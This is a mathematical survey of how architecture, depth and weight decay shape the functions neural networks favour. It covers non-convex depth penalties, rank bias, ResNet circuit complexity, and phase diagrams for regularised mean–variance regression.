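Howard and colleagues propose grouping neural networks into universality classes, as physicists do with materials that have the same exponents near a critical point but different constants. They describe a random network by a probability proportional to e^(−S[f]), where S[f] is an energy defined on whole functions, as in a field theory. At infinite width, the energy is half the squared RKHS norm for the covariance kernel. Finite width adds terms, which they divide into those that grow, persist or fade as one averages over finer detail. Two architectures belong to the same class if they share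 an infinite-width limit and the terms that matter near it.

Some equalities of this kind are theorems. Convolutional and locally connected networks without pooling have exactly the same Gaussian process. Fully connected ReLU networks of different depths have different kernels but share the decay rate k^(−d). Of these results, this is the closest to universality in the physicist's sense. Nakhleh and Nowak's equivalence is similar, with the same space but different constants.

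The general classification is a conjecture. Howard and colleagues derive the 1/k correction for one hidden layer of random units, but their diagrams of how the finite-width terms grow or fade are schematic, not derived from particular architectures. They acknowledge that it is unclear what averaging over finer detail means for inputs such as text or graphs, which have no natural length scale, and that trained networks are harder to treat than random ones. In the parity experiment, two networks with the same kernel up to scale learned different functions. To be useful, the classification would have to predict such differences from the architecture and the training method, which it doesn't yet do.

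### What vanishes and what remains

| Detail | Limit and assumptions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the hidden units | Any width | Vanishes exactly |
| Width | Fixed-kernel limit, or weight decay with one hidden layer and at least N + 1 units | Vanishes |
| Depth | Fixed-kernel limit, fully connected ReLU network with biases, inputs on the sphere | The space stays the same, but the norm changes |
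| Weight sharing | Gaussian-process limit without pooling | Vanishes, but probably matters in finite trained networks |
| Pooling with shared weights | Gaussian-process limit | Remains |
| Local connections | Gaussian-process limit | Remain |
| Smoothness of the activation | Fixed-kernel limit | Remains and can change the space |
| Choice among ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU and SiLU | Nakhleh and Nowak's norm at a fixed depth | The space stays the same, with constants that depend on depth |
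| Overall size of the starting weights | Infinite width | Remains and decides whether features change |
| Relative starting size of the layers | Fixed-kernel limit | Remains and can change the space |
| Optimiser and step size | Finite networks, and the choice of kernel at infinite width | Remain |
| All details except a universality class | Networks near a Gaussian-process limit | Conjecture |

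## How does depth change the penalty?

In a network with one hidden layer, weight decay acts as a sum of absolute values. The resulting penalty is convex, meaning that the penalty on the average of two functions is never larger than the average of their penalties. The penalty for a deeper network can lack this property, even when the network has no nonlinearity.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, so f(x) = W_L⋯W₂W₁x. Whatever its depth, it computes a linear function f(x) = Ax. Extra layers add no new functions and change only the penalty. The parameter cost is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the layers:

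C(θ) = (‖W₁‖² + … + ‖W_L‖²)/L

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W. At L = 2 this is half the sum of squares, as before. At other depths, dividing by L only rescales λ.

Suppose each layer is a single number and the product of these numbers must be s. The average of L positive numbers is at least the Lth root of their product, with equality when they are all the same. Therefore

(w₁² + … + w_L²)/L ≥ |s|^(2/L)

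This is neural balance with L layers instead of two. For a matrix A, the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … play the part of |s|. They are the half-lengths of the axes of the ellipsoid that A makes out of a sphere of radius 1, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank of A. Ongie and Parhi recall a result from the study of matrix factorisation, which gives the representation cost of f(x) = Ax as

R(f) = σ₁^(2/L) + σ₂^(2/L) + …

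At depth L = 2, the penalty is the sum of the singular values, which is a norm. As L grows, σ^(2/L) approaches 1 for every nonzero singular value σ, so the penalty approaches the rank.

Between these extremes the penalty is not convex. The matrix diag(1, 0) keeps the first of two inputs and deletes the second, and diag(0, 1) does the opposite. Each has a single nonzero singular value, 1, so its penalty is 1 at every depth. Their midpoint diag(½, ½) has two singular values of ½, so its penalty is 2 · (½)^(2/L), which is 1 at L = 2, about 1.26 at L = 3, 1.41 at L = 4 and 1.74 at L = 10. From L = 3 onwards, the set of matrices with penalty at most 1 contains both original matrices but not their midpoint.

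The change affects which of the functions that fit the data has the lowest penalty. Suppose the data require both diagonal entries of a 2 × 2 matrix to be 1 and leave the other two free. If both free entries equal a, with a between −1 and 1, the singular values are 1 + a and 1 − a. At L = 2 all of these matrices have the same penalty, 2. At L = 4 the penalty is √(1 + a) + √(1 − a), which is 2 at a = 0 but about 1.41 at a = 1 and a = −1, where the rank is 1. In the deeper network, either of these rank-one matrices therefore has a lower penalty than their average, the identity.

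The penalty also depends on how the layers are connected. In a diagonal linear network, each layer multiplies each coordinate by a separate weight, and weight decay favours functions that use few coordinates. In a convolutional linear network, weight decay favours functions with few Fourier frequencies.

### Deep ReLU networks

Ongie and Parhi prove that weight decay has a similar effect in fully connected ReLU networks, with the biases left out of the penalty. If one network computes f and another computes g, running them side by side and adding their outputs gives f + g. The squared weights add up, so R(f + g) ≤ R(f) + R(g). To multiply f by a positive number α, one can multiply the weights of every layer by α^(1/L) and adjust the biases, which gives

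R(αf) = α^(2/L) R(f)

Doubling a function doubles its cost at L = 2 but raises it by only 15% at L = 10.

A norm has to double when the function doubles, so the natural candidate is q(f) = R(f)^(L/2). From the bound on sums,

q(f + g)^(2/L) ≤ q(f)^(2/L) + q(g)^(2/L)

At L = 2 this is the triangle inequality. At greater depths it guarantees only that q(f + g) is at most 2^(L/2 − 1) times q(f) + q(g), a factor of 2 at L = 4 and 16 at L = 10. A measure of size that obeys the triangle inequality up to a constant factor is a quasi-norm, or a quasi-seminorm if it can be zero for nonzero functions. Here q is a quasi-seminorm because it is zero for all constant functions. Taking the larger of q(f) and the size of f at one fixed input gives a quasi-norm.

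With this quasi-norm, the native space is a quasi-Banach space at every depth. This means it is complete, so if the functions in a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence converges to a function in the space.

This result leaves open the possibility that q obeys the ordinary triangle inequality after all. Ongie and Parhi rule this out for L > 2 if the network has at least two inputs and two outputs and the set of possible inputs contains a small ball. A ReLU version of the diagonal matrices shows the reason. Let f(x) = ((x₁)₊, 0) and g(x) = (0, (x₂)₊). Each function can pass a single number through all the layers with weights of 1, so each costs 1. The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its slopes, with a row for each output and a column for each input. Where both inputs are positive, the midpoint of f and g has the Jacobian diag(½, ½). Ongie and Parhi prove that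 the two largest singular values of the Jacobian satisfy

σ₁σ₂ ≤ (R/2)^L

at almost every input. Here σ₁σ₂ = ¼, so the midpoint costs at least 2 · (½)^(2/L), exactly as in the linear case.

For a finite network, the bound follows from the linear result. Near a typical input, each ReLU either passes its value on or blocks it, so the network acts like a deep linear network with some units removed. The bound is harder to prove for limits of networks, because functions can converge while their slopes do not. For example, a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 approaches a flat line as its teeth shrink. The language model ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro produced the first proof that the set of low-penalty functions is not convex. Ongie and Parhi rewrote the proof with the help of another model, Claude Fable 5.

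The non-convexity theorem does not apply to ordinary regression with one output, where the Jacobian has at most one nonzero singular value. It also does not establish whether some true norm stays within constant factors of the quasi-norm. If one does, the native space could still be an ordinary Banach space under that norm, although weight decay would not minimise that norm.

Finite networks can still solve the function-space problem without convexity. For losses such as the squared error, Ongie and Parhi prove that a best function exists at every depth and that a network with at most N² units in each hidden layer can compute it. If every hidden layer has at least N² units, any global minimum of training with weight decay solves the function-space problem. With only one hidden layer, N + 1 units are enough.

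### Training without weight decay

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, had already disproved the hope that some norm would explain which fit gradient descent finds, but for training with no penalty in the objective. This hope broadened an earlier conjecture that gradient descent on a linear network with L = 2, started from very small weights, finds the fit with the smallest sum of singular values.

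Razin and Cohen's counterexample is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 at the top right, 1 at the bottom left, 0 at the bottom right and a missing entry, a, at the top left. The determinant is −1 for every a, so the singular values multiply to 1 and the rank is always 2. As a grows, the larger singular value grows roughly like a and the smaller one shrinks roughly like 1/a, so the matrix gets closer to having rank 1 while all its norms and quasi-norms grow without bound. For linear networks of any depth L ≥ 2, Razin and Cohen prove that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps moves a towards infinity as the loss falls to zero, with probability at least one half over the random starting weights.

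Weight decay gives the opposite result. The representation cost is σ^(2/L) + σ^(−2/L), where σ is the larger singular value. This cost is smallest at σ = 1, which means a = 0. For L = 4, it is 2 at a = 0 and about 3.5 at a = 10.

Ongie and Parhi present their non-convexity theorem as a mathematical justification for Razin and Cohen's view. Both results count against norms, but they are only loosely connected. A quasi-norm exactly describes the penalty under weight decay, whereas Razin and Cohen's example also rules out quasi-norms. Razin and Cohen suggest that unpenalised training minimises rank instead. In their experiments, gradient descent also favoured low rank in tensor factorisations, which correspond to a particular kind of nonlinear network.

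### What a second hidden layer makes possible

Adding a layer never removes a function from the native space. Any output z equals (z)₊ − (−z)₊, so one more ReLU layer can pass it on unchanged. Ongie and Parhi use this identity to show that, for a network f with D outputs, the penalty at depth L + 1 is at most (2L · R(f) + 2D)/(L + 1), where R(f) is the penalty at depth L.

Adding a second hidden layer (going from L = 2 to L = 3) strictly enlarges the space of functions with finite penalty if there are at least two inputs. For example, the pyramid (1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)₊ has infinite penalty with one hidden layer, but a network with two hidden layers can represent it using five units, four for |x₁| + |x₂| and one for the outer ReLU. After balancing the layers, the penalty is at most 16^(1/3), or about 2.5. With 100 inputs, the same construction gives a penalty of at most about 34.

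Much less is known about networks with more than two hidden layers. Ongie and Parhi leave open whether a third hidden layer enlarges the native space again, and whether very deep networks can reach every function of bounded slope. Nobody has found a function with finitely many linear pieces that needs more than two hidden layers to be represented exactly. Two hidden layers are provably enough for such functions with up to 11 inputs.

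The pyramid's penalty at L = 2 is infinite when a network must match it over the whole input space, but data occupy a bounded region and a fit only has to be approximate. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* shows that a large gap between L = 2 and L = 3 remains even under these weaker conditions. The inputs are pairs of d-dimensional unit vectors drawn uniformly at random. The target function multiplies their inner product by √d and applies a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1. A network with L = 3 can approximate this target with a penalty of order d^(5/2), using one hidden layer for the inner product and the other for the sawtooth. With L = 2, the penalty grows exponentially with d, however wide the network is.

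The lower bound combines two results. First, a narrower network with about the same penalty can approximate a wide network with L = 2 and penalty R, and a width just above 3R²/ε² is enough for an error of ε. Second, Amit Daniely showed in 2017 that networks with L = 2 need exponential width to approximate targets of this kind, unless their weights are exponentially large. If R were moderate, the narrower network would have neither, which would contradict Daniely's result.

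The gap in cost also affects how many examples learning requires. With N examples, there is usually a network with L = 2 that fits them all at a cost of order N^((d+3)/(d−1)), which is nearly proportional to N when d is large. The penalised fit never has a higher cost than this. Unless N is exponential in d, its cost is therefore lower than that of any function that resembles the target, and its expected squared error stays above 0.0001, even if one chooses λ knowing the target. With L = 3, on the order of d¹⁵/ε² examples are enough for an error of ε. For such inputs, networks with L = 3 can also learn from polynomially many examples whatever networks with L = 2 can.

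The bounds are loose, as the fifteenth power suggests, and they apply to penalised minimisers, not to the networks that gradient descent finds. The target also oscillates faster as d grows, so it may not resemble the functions that practical networks learn. When the paper appeared in 2024, it was still unknown whether a comparable gap exists for targets whose steepness stays bounded.

### A norm under which depth hardly matters

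Nakhleh and Nowak reach a very different conclusion about depth. The norm they use to compare activation functions obeys the triangle inequality at every depth. In a ReLU network, this norm is at most the path norm, which multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output and sums these products over all paths.

Write ‖f‖_L for this norm at depth L. For a single input between −1 and 1, with first-layer weights and biases also limited to that range, they prove that

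‖f‖_L ≤ ‖f‖₂ ≤ 2‖f‖_L

for every function f and every depth. Any number of extra layers can therefore reduce the norm by at most half. Nakhleh and Nowak call this depth saturation.

Suppose a function f crosses zero with slope −s, stays negative for a while and crosses back with slope t. Its slope must change by at least s + t in between. A ReLU cuts off the negative part, so the function now bends by s at the first crossing and by t at the second, which is also s + t in total. The ReLU adds bending only if a negative stretch reaches the end of the interval, as when it turns the straight line x into a ramp. Nakhleh and Nowak account for this case by adding terms for the values and slopes of f at the two ends to the total bending. Neither a ReLU nor a weighted average can increase this sum. It is at most 2 for the first layer's straight lines, so it is at most 2 at every depth.

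A famous example seems to contradict this. Let T be the tent function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is zero for negative x. Each further application of T doubles the number of peaks, so applying it ten times gives 512 peaks, with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. A network with one hidden layer needs a unit for every bend, but a deep network can use one layer of two units, (x)₊ and (x − ½)₊, for each application, because T(x) = 2(x)₊ − 4(x − ½)₊ for x up to 1. Balancing the weights of this deep network gives the upper bound on the weight-decay penalty in the table.

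| Measure of size for the 512-tooth function | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 1,024 | 20 |
| Weight-decay cost, averaged over layers | 2.1 million | at most 26 |
| Nakhleh and Nowak's norm | at least 2.1 million | at least 1 million |

Both conclusions are correct, because the two penalties treat rescaling differently. Doubling all the weights of a ReLU network with L = 11, with suitable changes to the biases, multiplies its output by 2¹¹ = 2,048. The sum of squared weights only quadruples, but Nakhleh and Nowak's norm grows by a factor of 2,048. Weight decay therefore penalises a steep function relatively lightly when the network spreads the amplification moderately across its layers. The sawtooth depends on this repeated amplification. If T is scaled down to a height of at most ½, applying it repeatedly produces no new teeth and can only shrink the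 tent.

The two measures obey the inequality

‖f‖_L ≤ R(f)^(L/2)

if R counts the first-layer biases as well as the weights. For the network with ten hidden layers, an average cost of 26 per layer corresponds to a bound of 60 million on the norm. If R(f) is at most 1, the norm is also at most 1, and depth saturation applies to weight decay too. For a single input, depth can thus make highly oscillating functions cheap only if the average squared size of the layers is greater than 1.

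Nakhleh and Nowak extend the limit on oscillation to several inputs by restricting the function to a line. For inputs in a ball of radius 1, a function with norm at most 1 can bend by a total of at most 2 along any line through the centre, whatever its depth. They conclude that many published benefits of depth rely on compounded rescaling. This explanation fits the gap between L = 2 and L = 3 less easily. At L = 3 the norm is at most R^(3/2), so if the penalty for approximating the target grows polynomially with d, the norm does too. At L = 2, where the norm and the weight-decay penalty agree up to a constant factor, both must grow exponentially. A second hidden layer can therefore help with many inputs even under a true norm, and the depth saturation result applies to functions of one input.

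### Very deep networks and rank

In linear networks, the penalty approaches the rank of the linear map as depth increases. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, looked for the corresponding quantity in ReLU networks. A nonlinear function has no single natural rank, so he used two definitions. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank of the function's Jacobian over all inputs. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which the function can be written as two piecewise linear steps, one that maps the input to k numbers and one that maps those numbers to the output.

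For a function with finitely many linear pieces on a bounded region, Jacot proves that

Jacobian rank ≤ limit of R(f) as L → ∞ ≤ bottleneck rank

The upper bound comes from a construction in which the first few layers reduce the input to k numbers, the last few compute the output, and the layers in between copy the k numbers unchanged. Copying k numbers takes k weights of 1, so each middle layer contributes k to the sum of squares, and the average over all layers approaches k as depth grows. The lower bound follows from applying the linear result to the Jacobian at each point.

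The two ranks usually agree. One exception is the function that clips each of two inputs to the range from −1 to 1, applied only to the ring of points outside the square with corners (±1, ±1). It moves every point onto the outline of the square, so its Jacobian rank is 1. Its bottleneck rank is 2, because you can't give each point on a closed loop a different number without a jump somewhere. Jacot conjectures that the limiting cost always equals the bottleneck rank, which would be 2 here. Ongie and Parhi extended the lower bound to all functions of bounded slope, but the upper bound for these functions remains open.

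Weight decay in a very deep network can push the rank of the learned function too low. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite data set with distinct inputs by projecting the inputs onto a line where no two overlap, then following a piecewise linear path through the required outputs. The best fit therefore has a penalty of at most 1 + C_N/L, where C_N depends on the N data points. Once L is large compared with C_N, the second singular value of the Jacobian shrinks at least as fast as 2^(−L/2), up to a constant factor, so the learned function varies almost entirely in one direction at any point. This is harmful if the true function has a higher rank. The preference for low rank rarely causes problems in a linear network, because a linear function of rank 1 usually can't fit the data.

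More data can correct the error. The path through the outputs gets longer and more irregular as points are added, so C_N grows without bound if k is greater than 1. The penalty on the true function is at most k + C/L, where C doesn't depend on N. Comparing the two bounds suggests that the rank-one fit has the smaller penalty only when L exceeds about (C_N − C)/(k − 1). Jacot therefore argues that the best fit recovers the true rank over a range of intermediate depths, and that this range widens as the data set grows.

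If a network has only one output, both ranks are 1 for every nonconstant function with finitely many linear pieces. The limiting penalty is then the same for a straight line and a 512-tooth sawtooth, so we can't use rank to predict which scalar function a very deep network will favour.

### ResNets and circuit size

In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) later proposed a different penalty that keeps most of the convexity otherwise lost with depth. He studies residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. He compares their weights with the number of gates in the smallest digital circuit that computes the same function with an error of at most ε. The circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates and works on binary versions of the input and output.

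Suppose the number of gates a circuit needs to approximate a function to within error ε grows like ε^(−γ) as ε shrinks. Jacot shows that if γ is greater than 2, circuit size leads to a measure of complexity that is convex up to a constant factor. This is because a circuit can approximate an average of many functions by sampling some of them, as in Barron's argument for hidden units. The sampling requires about 1/ε² functions, but most can be approximated crudely with few gates, and only a few must be approximated accurately. When γ > 2, the accurate approximations use most of the gates, so the average needs roughly as many gates as a single function. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo", Monte Carlo being the standard name for estimation by random sampling. Published error curves for language models, in which the error falls as slowly as N^(−0.095), would put γ far above 2.

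To convert a network into a circuit, Jacot adds up the absolute values of the weights, each multiplied by a measure of how strongly it affects the output. If this total is M, randomly deleting all but about M²/ε² of the connections and strengthening the rest to compensate changes the output by only about ε. Digital gates can then simulate the remaining connections. To convert circuits into a network, Jacot combines a sequence of increasingly accurate circuits into one ResNet.

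Translating a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates, so if the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimising the ResNet penalty might lead to one with a million. The penalty also requires a degree of continuity that circuit size does not, so the ResNet result excludes a step from 0 to 1, which is trivial for a circuit. Jacot suggests that ResNet training approximately searches for small circuits, which would be remarkable because no known algorithm does this much better than brute force. His theorems establish the link for the minimum of the penalty but do not show that gradient descent reaches it. He leaves for later work the goal of finding a differentiable, convex version for which one could prove this.

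### The penalty that practitioners use

In practice, weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, as Nakhleh and Nowak note when comparing it with their own norm. For a deep, fully connected ReLU network, it therefore penalises functions by Ongie and Parhi's representation cost, which Jacot's ranks bound in the limit of large depth.

| Penalty on the weights | Are the cheap functions a convex set? | Standard in practice? |
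|---|---|---|
| Squared weights, L = 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Squared weights, L > 2 | No, with at least two inputs and two outputs | Yes |
| Products of absolute weights along paths (Nakhleh and Nowak) | Yes, if limits are included | No |
| Absolute weights scaled by their effect on the output (Jacot) | Only approximately | No |

The path norm is still useful for networks trained with weight decay because it is at most R(f)^(L/2). Nakhleh and Nowak show that ReLU functions with path norm at most 1 can match random labels on N points only to a degree of order √((L + log d)/N), which grows slowly with depth. The same limit applies to every network whose average squared layer size, counting the first-layer biases, is at most 1. For larger weights, the bound is multiplied by R(f)^(L/2), which is 1,024 when R(f) = 2 and L = 20.

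## Can a penalty chosen by analogy predict how networks that estimate their own noise fail?

The representation cost is derived from a network's weights. Wong-Toi and colleagues chose the Dirichlet energy without such a derivation, because it resembles weight decay in some respects. They used it to study mean–variance regression, in which one network predicts a value and another predicts how noisy that value is. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory and looked more closely at how repeated training runs differ.

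For an input x, the mean network outputs μ(x) and the precision network outputs Λ(x), the inverse of the variance. A precision of 4 means a variance of ¼ and a standard deviation of ½. Because the precision depends on x, the model can estimate more noise for some inputs than for others.

### Why maximum likelihood fails

The standard way to train both networks is maximum likelihood, which looks for the functions that make the observed labels most probable. If the noise is Gaussian, an example with label y adds

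½Λ(x)(μ(x) − y)² − ½ log Λ(x)

to the loss, apart from a constant. The first term makes errors more expensive where the precision is high, and the second rewards high precision.

For a fixed error r = μ(x) − y, the loss is lowest at Λ = 1/r², where the predicted standard deviation equals the size of the error. This minimum is ½ + log|r|, which falls without limit as the error shrinks. If the mean network fits the point exactly, the loss is −½ log Λ, which has no minimum because it keeps falling as Λ grows. It is −2.3 at Λ = 10², −4.6 at 10⁴ and −6.9 at 10⁶. An overparameterised mean network can fit every point exactly, and one exact fit is enough to leave the loss without a minimum.

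Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that this collapse accelerates. Once the error is zero, the slope of the loss with respect to the variance σ² is 1/(2σ²), so the pull towards zero variance strengthens as the variance shrinks.

The opposite failure, in which the mean stays flat, is also common. The precision network can then set the standard deviation at each training point to the size of the error there, which treats the whole pattern in the data as noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues report that even a tiny penalty on the mean network can cause this.

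The divergence depends on reusing the same labels. If the loss is averaged over fresh labels with noise variance v, even a perfect mean leaves an average loss of ½Λv − ½ log Λ, which is smallest at the finite value Λ = 1/v. Wong-Toi and colleagues make this distinction in the extended version and apply their divergence results only to a fixed set of labels that the mean can reproduce.

### From two networks to two free functions

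Adding weight decay to both networks gives the objective

ρ · loss + (1 − ρ)[γ|θ|² + (1 − γ)|φ|²]

where θ are the weights of the mean network and φ those of the precision network. Both ρ and γ lie between 0 and 1. A larger ρ gives the data more weight relative to the penalties, and γ is the share of the penalty that falls on the mean. Dividing by ρ shows that the two weight-decay coefficients are

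α = γ(1 − ρ)/ρ for the mean and β = (1 − γ)(1 − ρ)/ρ for the precision.

The coefficients α and β can be arbitrarily large, but ρ and γ lie in a square, so one diagram can cover the whole range.

Wong-Toi and colleagues then replace both networks with free functions and both sums of squared weights with Dirichlet energies. They also replace the list of labels with a function y(x) that has a value at every input. With p(x) for the density of the inputs, the energy to minimise is

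E(μ, Λ) = ∫ p(x) { ρ[½Λ(μ − y)² − ½ log Λ] + (1 − ρ)[γ|∇μ|² + (1 − γ)|∇Λ|²] } dx

where μ, Λ and y all depend on x. To their earlier grounds for using the Dirichlet energy, Wong-Toi and colleagues later added that penalising the squared output of each function would not do, because it would pull predictions towards zero instead of making the functions simpler. They also cite a statistical precedent from 2004, in which Yuan and Wahba put separate roughness penalties on the mean and the noise.

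### The equations for the best functions

At a minimum of the energy, a small change to either function has no first-order effect. Changing μ to μ + εh, for a small number ε and any smooth function h, changes the energy by ε times

∫ p { ρΛ(μ − y)h + 2(1 − ρ)γ ∇μ·∇h } dx

Integrating the second term by parts moves the derivative from h to p∇μ. If μ has zero slope across the boundary of the region, this gives

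∫ h { ρpΛ(μ − y) − 2(1 − ρ)γ ∇·(p∇μ) } dx

This must be zero for every h, so the expression in braces must be zero everywhere. Dividing by ρp, and repeating the steps for Λ, gives the two Euler–Lagrange equations:

Λ(μ − y) = 2α(Δμ + ∇log p·∇μ)

(μ − y)² − 1/Λ = 4β(ΔΛ + ∇log p·∇Λ)

Here Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives. At a peak of μ the gradient is zero and the Laplacian is at most zero, so the mean cannot lie above the data there. The penalty therefore flattens peaks, but less where Λ is large. If β = 0, the second equation makes the predicted variance equal the squared error at every point.

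The two equations create a feedback loop. A closer fit leaves smaller errors, which raise the precision, and higher precision makes the mean fit even more closely.

The published equations differ from these. In their first paper, Wong-Toi and colleagues multiply the penalties by p(x) in the energy but put Δμ/p and ΔΛ/p on the right-hand sides, which is correct only if p(x) does not multiply the penalties. This discrepancy affects their conclusion that the penalty acts more strongly where data are sparse. In the energy they state, the density multiplies both the fit and the penalty, so it cancels where it is locally constant. Two such regions have the same effective penalty even if one has ten times as much data.

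The extended version restores the weighting but keeps the old interpretation and reverses a sign. Suppose the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Λ is fixed at 1 and y = cos(kx), with k a multiple of π. The equation derived above gives μ = y/(1 + 2αk²), a smoothed copy of the data. The printed sign gives μ = y/(1 − 2αk²), which amplifies the pattern when α is small. Neither mistake affects the numerical solutions, because Wong-Toi and colleagues minimise the energy directly on an evenly spaced grid.

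### What happens at the extremes

With ρ = 1 there is no penalty, and the equations become Λ(μ − y) = 0 and (μ − y)² = 1/Λ. Since Λ is positive, the first equation requires a perfect fit, μ = y. The second then requires 1/Λ = 0, which no finite precision satisfies. With ρ = 0 the data have no effect, and every pair of constant functions is a minimum.

Wong-Toi and colleagues also prove that the energy has no lower bound if γ is 0 or 1, meaning that only one of the functions has a penalty. They set μ = y and Λ = C, a constant. The energy is then

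−(ρ/2) log C + (1 − ρ)γ ∫ p|∇y|² dx

They assume that the integral is finite. It also doesn't depend on C, so the energy falls to minus infinity as C grows. They conclude that both functions need a penalty.

However, the same example works for every γ between 0 and 1, because a constant precision has zero Dirichlet energy however large it is. Penalising both functions is therefore not enough. Their proof that a minimum exists also assumes that Λ stays between two fixed bounds. They describe this assumption as a mathematical convenience and allow the bounds to be as wide as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰. But the upper bound is what keeps the energy from falling for ever, even when one penalty is missing. Without it, any finite solution is at best a local minimum.

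Networks can avoid this problem if weight decay also applies to the biases. The precision network can then reach a large constant output only by increasing its weights or biases, and their squared size grows much faster than log Λ. If weight decay doesn't apply to the output bias, the network has the same weakness as the field theory.

### A simple case with a sharp transition

The sudden changes in the theory already appear in a problem with one unknown number. Let the data again be spread evenly from 0 to 1, with y = √2 cos(kx), so that the average of y² is 1. Consider only means of the form μ = my, where m is the fraction of the pattern that the mean captures, and let the precision be constant. The average squared error is (1 − m)², so the best precision is 1/(1 − m)². The Dirichlet energy of the mean is m²k². Substituting both and dividing by ρ gives

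½ + log(1 − m) + cm², with c = αk²

The derivative is zero where 2cm(1 − m) = 1. Because m(1 − m) is at most ¼, this requires c ≥ 2. At c = 10, the energy has a local minimum at m = 0.05, where the mean is nearly flat. As the penalty weakens, the minimum moves up towards m = ½ and disappears when c reaches 2. The energy then decreases all the way to a perfect fit, so a tiny change in the penalty takes the mean from half of the pattern to all of it.

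For a solution to be useful, the mean must leave some error. Noise usually varies much faster with x than the underlying pattern, so a mean that fits the noise adds far more to the Dirichlet energy than one that fits only the pattern. If noise of variance v remains after the mean has captured the pattern, the best precision is 1/v and nothing diverges.

### Five regions

Wong-Toi and colleagues divide the square of ρ and γ into five regions, by analogy with the phase diagrams that physicists draw for materials.

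| Region | Where it lies | Mean | Predicted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both underfit | ρ near 0 | Flat | Constant |
| Mean underfits | Larger ρ, with most of the penalty on the mean | Flat | Varies to account for the errors |
| Precision overfits | Weak penalties, almost entirely on the mean | Leaves sizeable errors | Matches each error |
| Mean overfits | ρ near 1 or γ near 0 | Passes through nearly every label | Close to zero |
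| Stable | Between the others | Follows the main pattern | Follows real changes in the noise |

The equations explain the behaviour at the edges of the square but not where the boundaries lie inside it. Wong-Toi and colleagues find the regions by computing solutions. They leave for future work the shape and position of the boundaries and whether each is sharp or gradual.

### How well do trained networks match?

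The field-theory calculations use three artificial data sets with one input, each in a varying-noise and a constant-noise version. In the varying-noise version of Sine, the mean is 2 sin(4πx) and the standard deviation of the noise is sin(6πx) + 1.25. Wong-Toi and colleagues put 4,096 evenly spaced points on an interval, give each point a label, and minimise the energy by gradient descent for 20 values of ρ and 20 of γ. The networks receive only 64 of these points. Each network has three hidden layers of 128 leaky ReLU units. The mean network trains alone at first, then together with the noise network.

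Wong-Toi and colleagues also trained networks on four standard data sets from the UC Irvine (UCI) repository, on concrete strength, house prices, power-plant output and the resistance of yacht hulls. The data sets have 4 to 13 inputs and 204 to 6,379 training examples. The diagrams cover 22 values of each parameter, or 484 combinations, with six runs per combination.

All the diagrams show the same regions in the same order. The measures include the error of the mean, the error of the predicted standard deviation, and the Dirichlet energy of each function. For networks, the Dirichlet energy is an average over data points. The boundary between a flat and an overfitted mean is especially sharp in the Dirichlet energy of the mean, though the boundary's position varies between data sets. Networks with one and two hidden layers gave a similar diagram for the concrete data, which supports the claim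 that the pattern doesn't depend on one architecture.

The precision stays flat over a larger part of the diagram than the mean does. In the field theory, the choice of Λ as the penalised variable may contribute to this. The Dirichlet energy of Λ is the same for a rise from 1 to 2 as for a rise from 100 to 101 over the same distance, although the first reduces the standard deviation by 29% and the second by 0.5%.

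Compared with the field theory, the networks clearly have sharper boundaries and less agreement between runs. Wong-Toi and colleagues found penalty settings at which some networks overfitted and others underfitted, though only their random starting weights differed. Independently trained networks often changed regime at different penalty strengths. The field-theory solutions also started from random values, but almost all runs with the same penalties converged to the same solution.

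The diagrams show averages over six runs, which can hide this disagreement. If three runs overfit and three underfit, the average describes none of them. Wong-Toi and colleagues compare the disagreement to phase coexistence, as when ice and water exist at the same temperature, and suggest using it to measure uncertainty about the learned function. They also reformulate the theory in Bayesian terms, treating the penalties as a prior and the pair of functions that minimises the energy as the most probable pair. But they approximate the posterior by repeating the minimisation from different starting points. Since these minimisations nearly always agree, the method reproduces little of the variation among networks.

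They do not expect a detailed match. They say the theory leaves out the training path and the architecture's nonlinearities, and doesn't reproduce how abrupt some of the networks' transitions are. The agreement is also a fairly weak test of the Dirichlet energy in particular, because any penalty that is zero for constant functions and grows with variation would produce flat functions at one extreme and overfitting at the other.

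### Searching along one line

Wong-Toi and colleagues use the diagram to simplify tuning by searching only the diagonal ρ = 1 − γ instead of every combination of ρ and γ. The diagonal runs from the corner where both functions are flat to the corner where the mean overfits, and in their diagrams it crosses the stable region. With 22 values per parameter, this reduces the search from 484 combinations to 22, although they used a finer grid of about 100 points on the diagonal.

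| ρ | γ | Coefficient for the mean, α | Coefficient for the precision, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

Past the line's midpoint, the precision gets the stronger penalty, which agrees with advice that Sluijterman and colleagues published in 2024. The theory doesn't guarantee that the line crosses the stable region, because it doesn't determine where the regions' boundaries are. The flat-mean and overfitted-mean regions touch in part of the diagram, so a path between the two corners could miss the stable region.

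To choose a model, Wong-Toi and colleagues find the point on the diagonal with the lowest error for the mean and the point with the lowest error for the standard deviation, then take the midpoint on a logit scale. They compare the result with β-NLL, a 2022 method by Seitzer and colleagues that multiplies each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance. One comparison uses data from ClimSim, a climate simulation. They trained the networks on about 10 million examples to predict direct sunlight from 124 inputs, and tested them on 7,209 examples.

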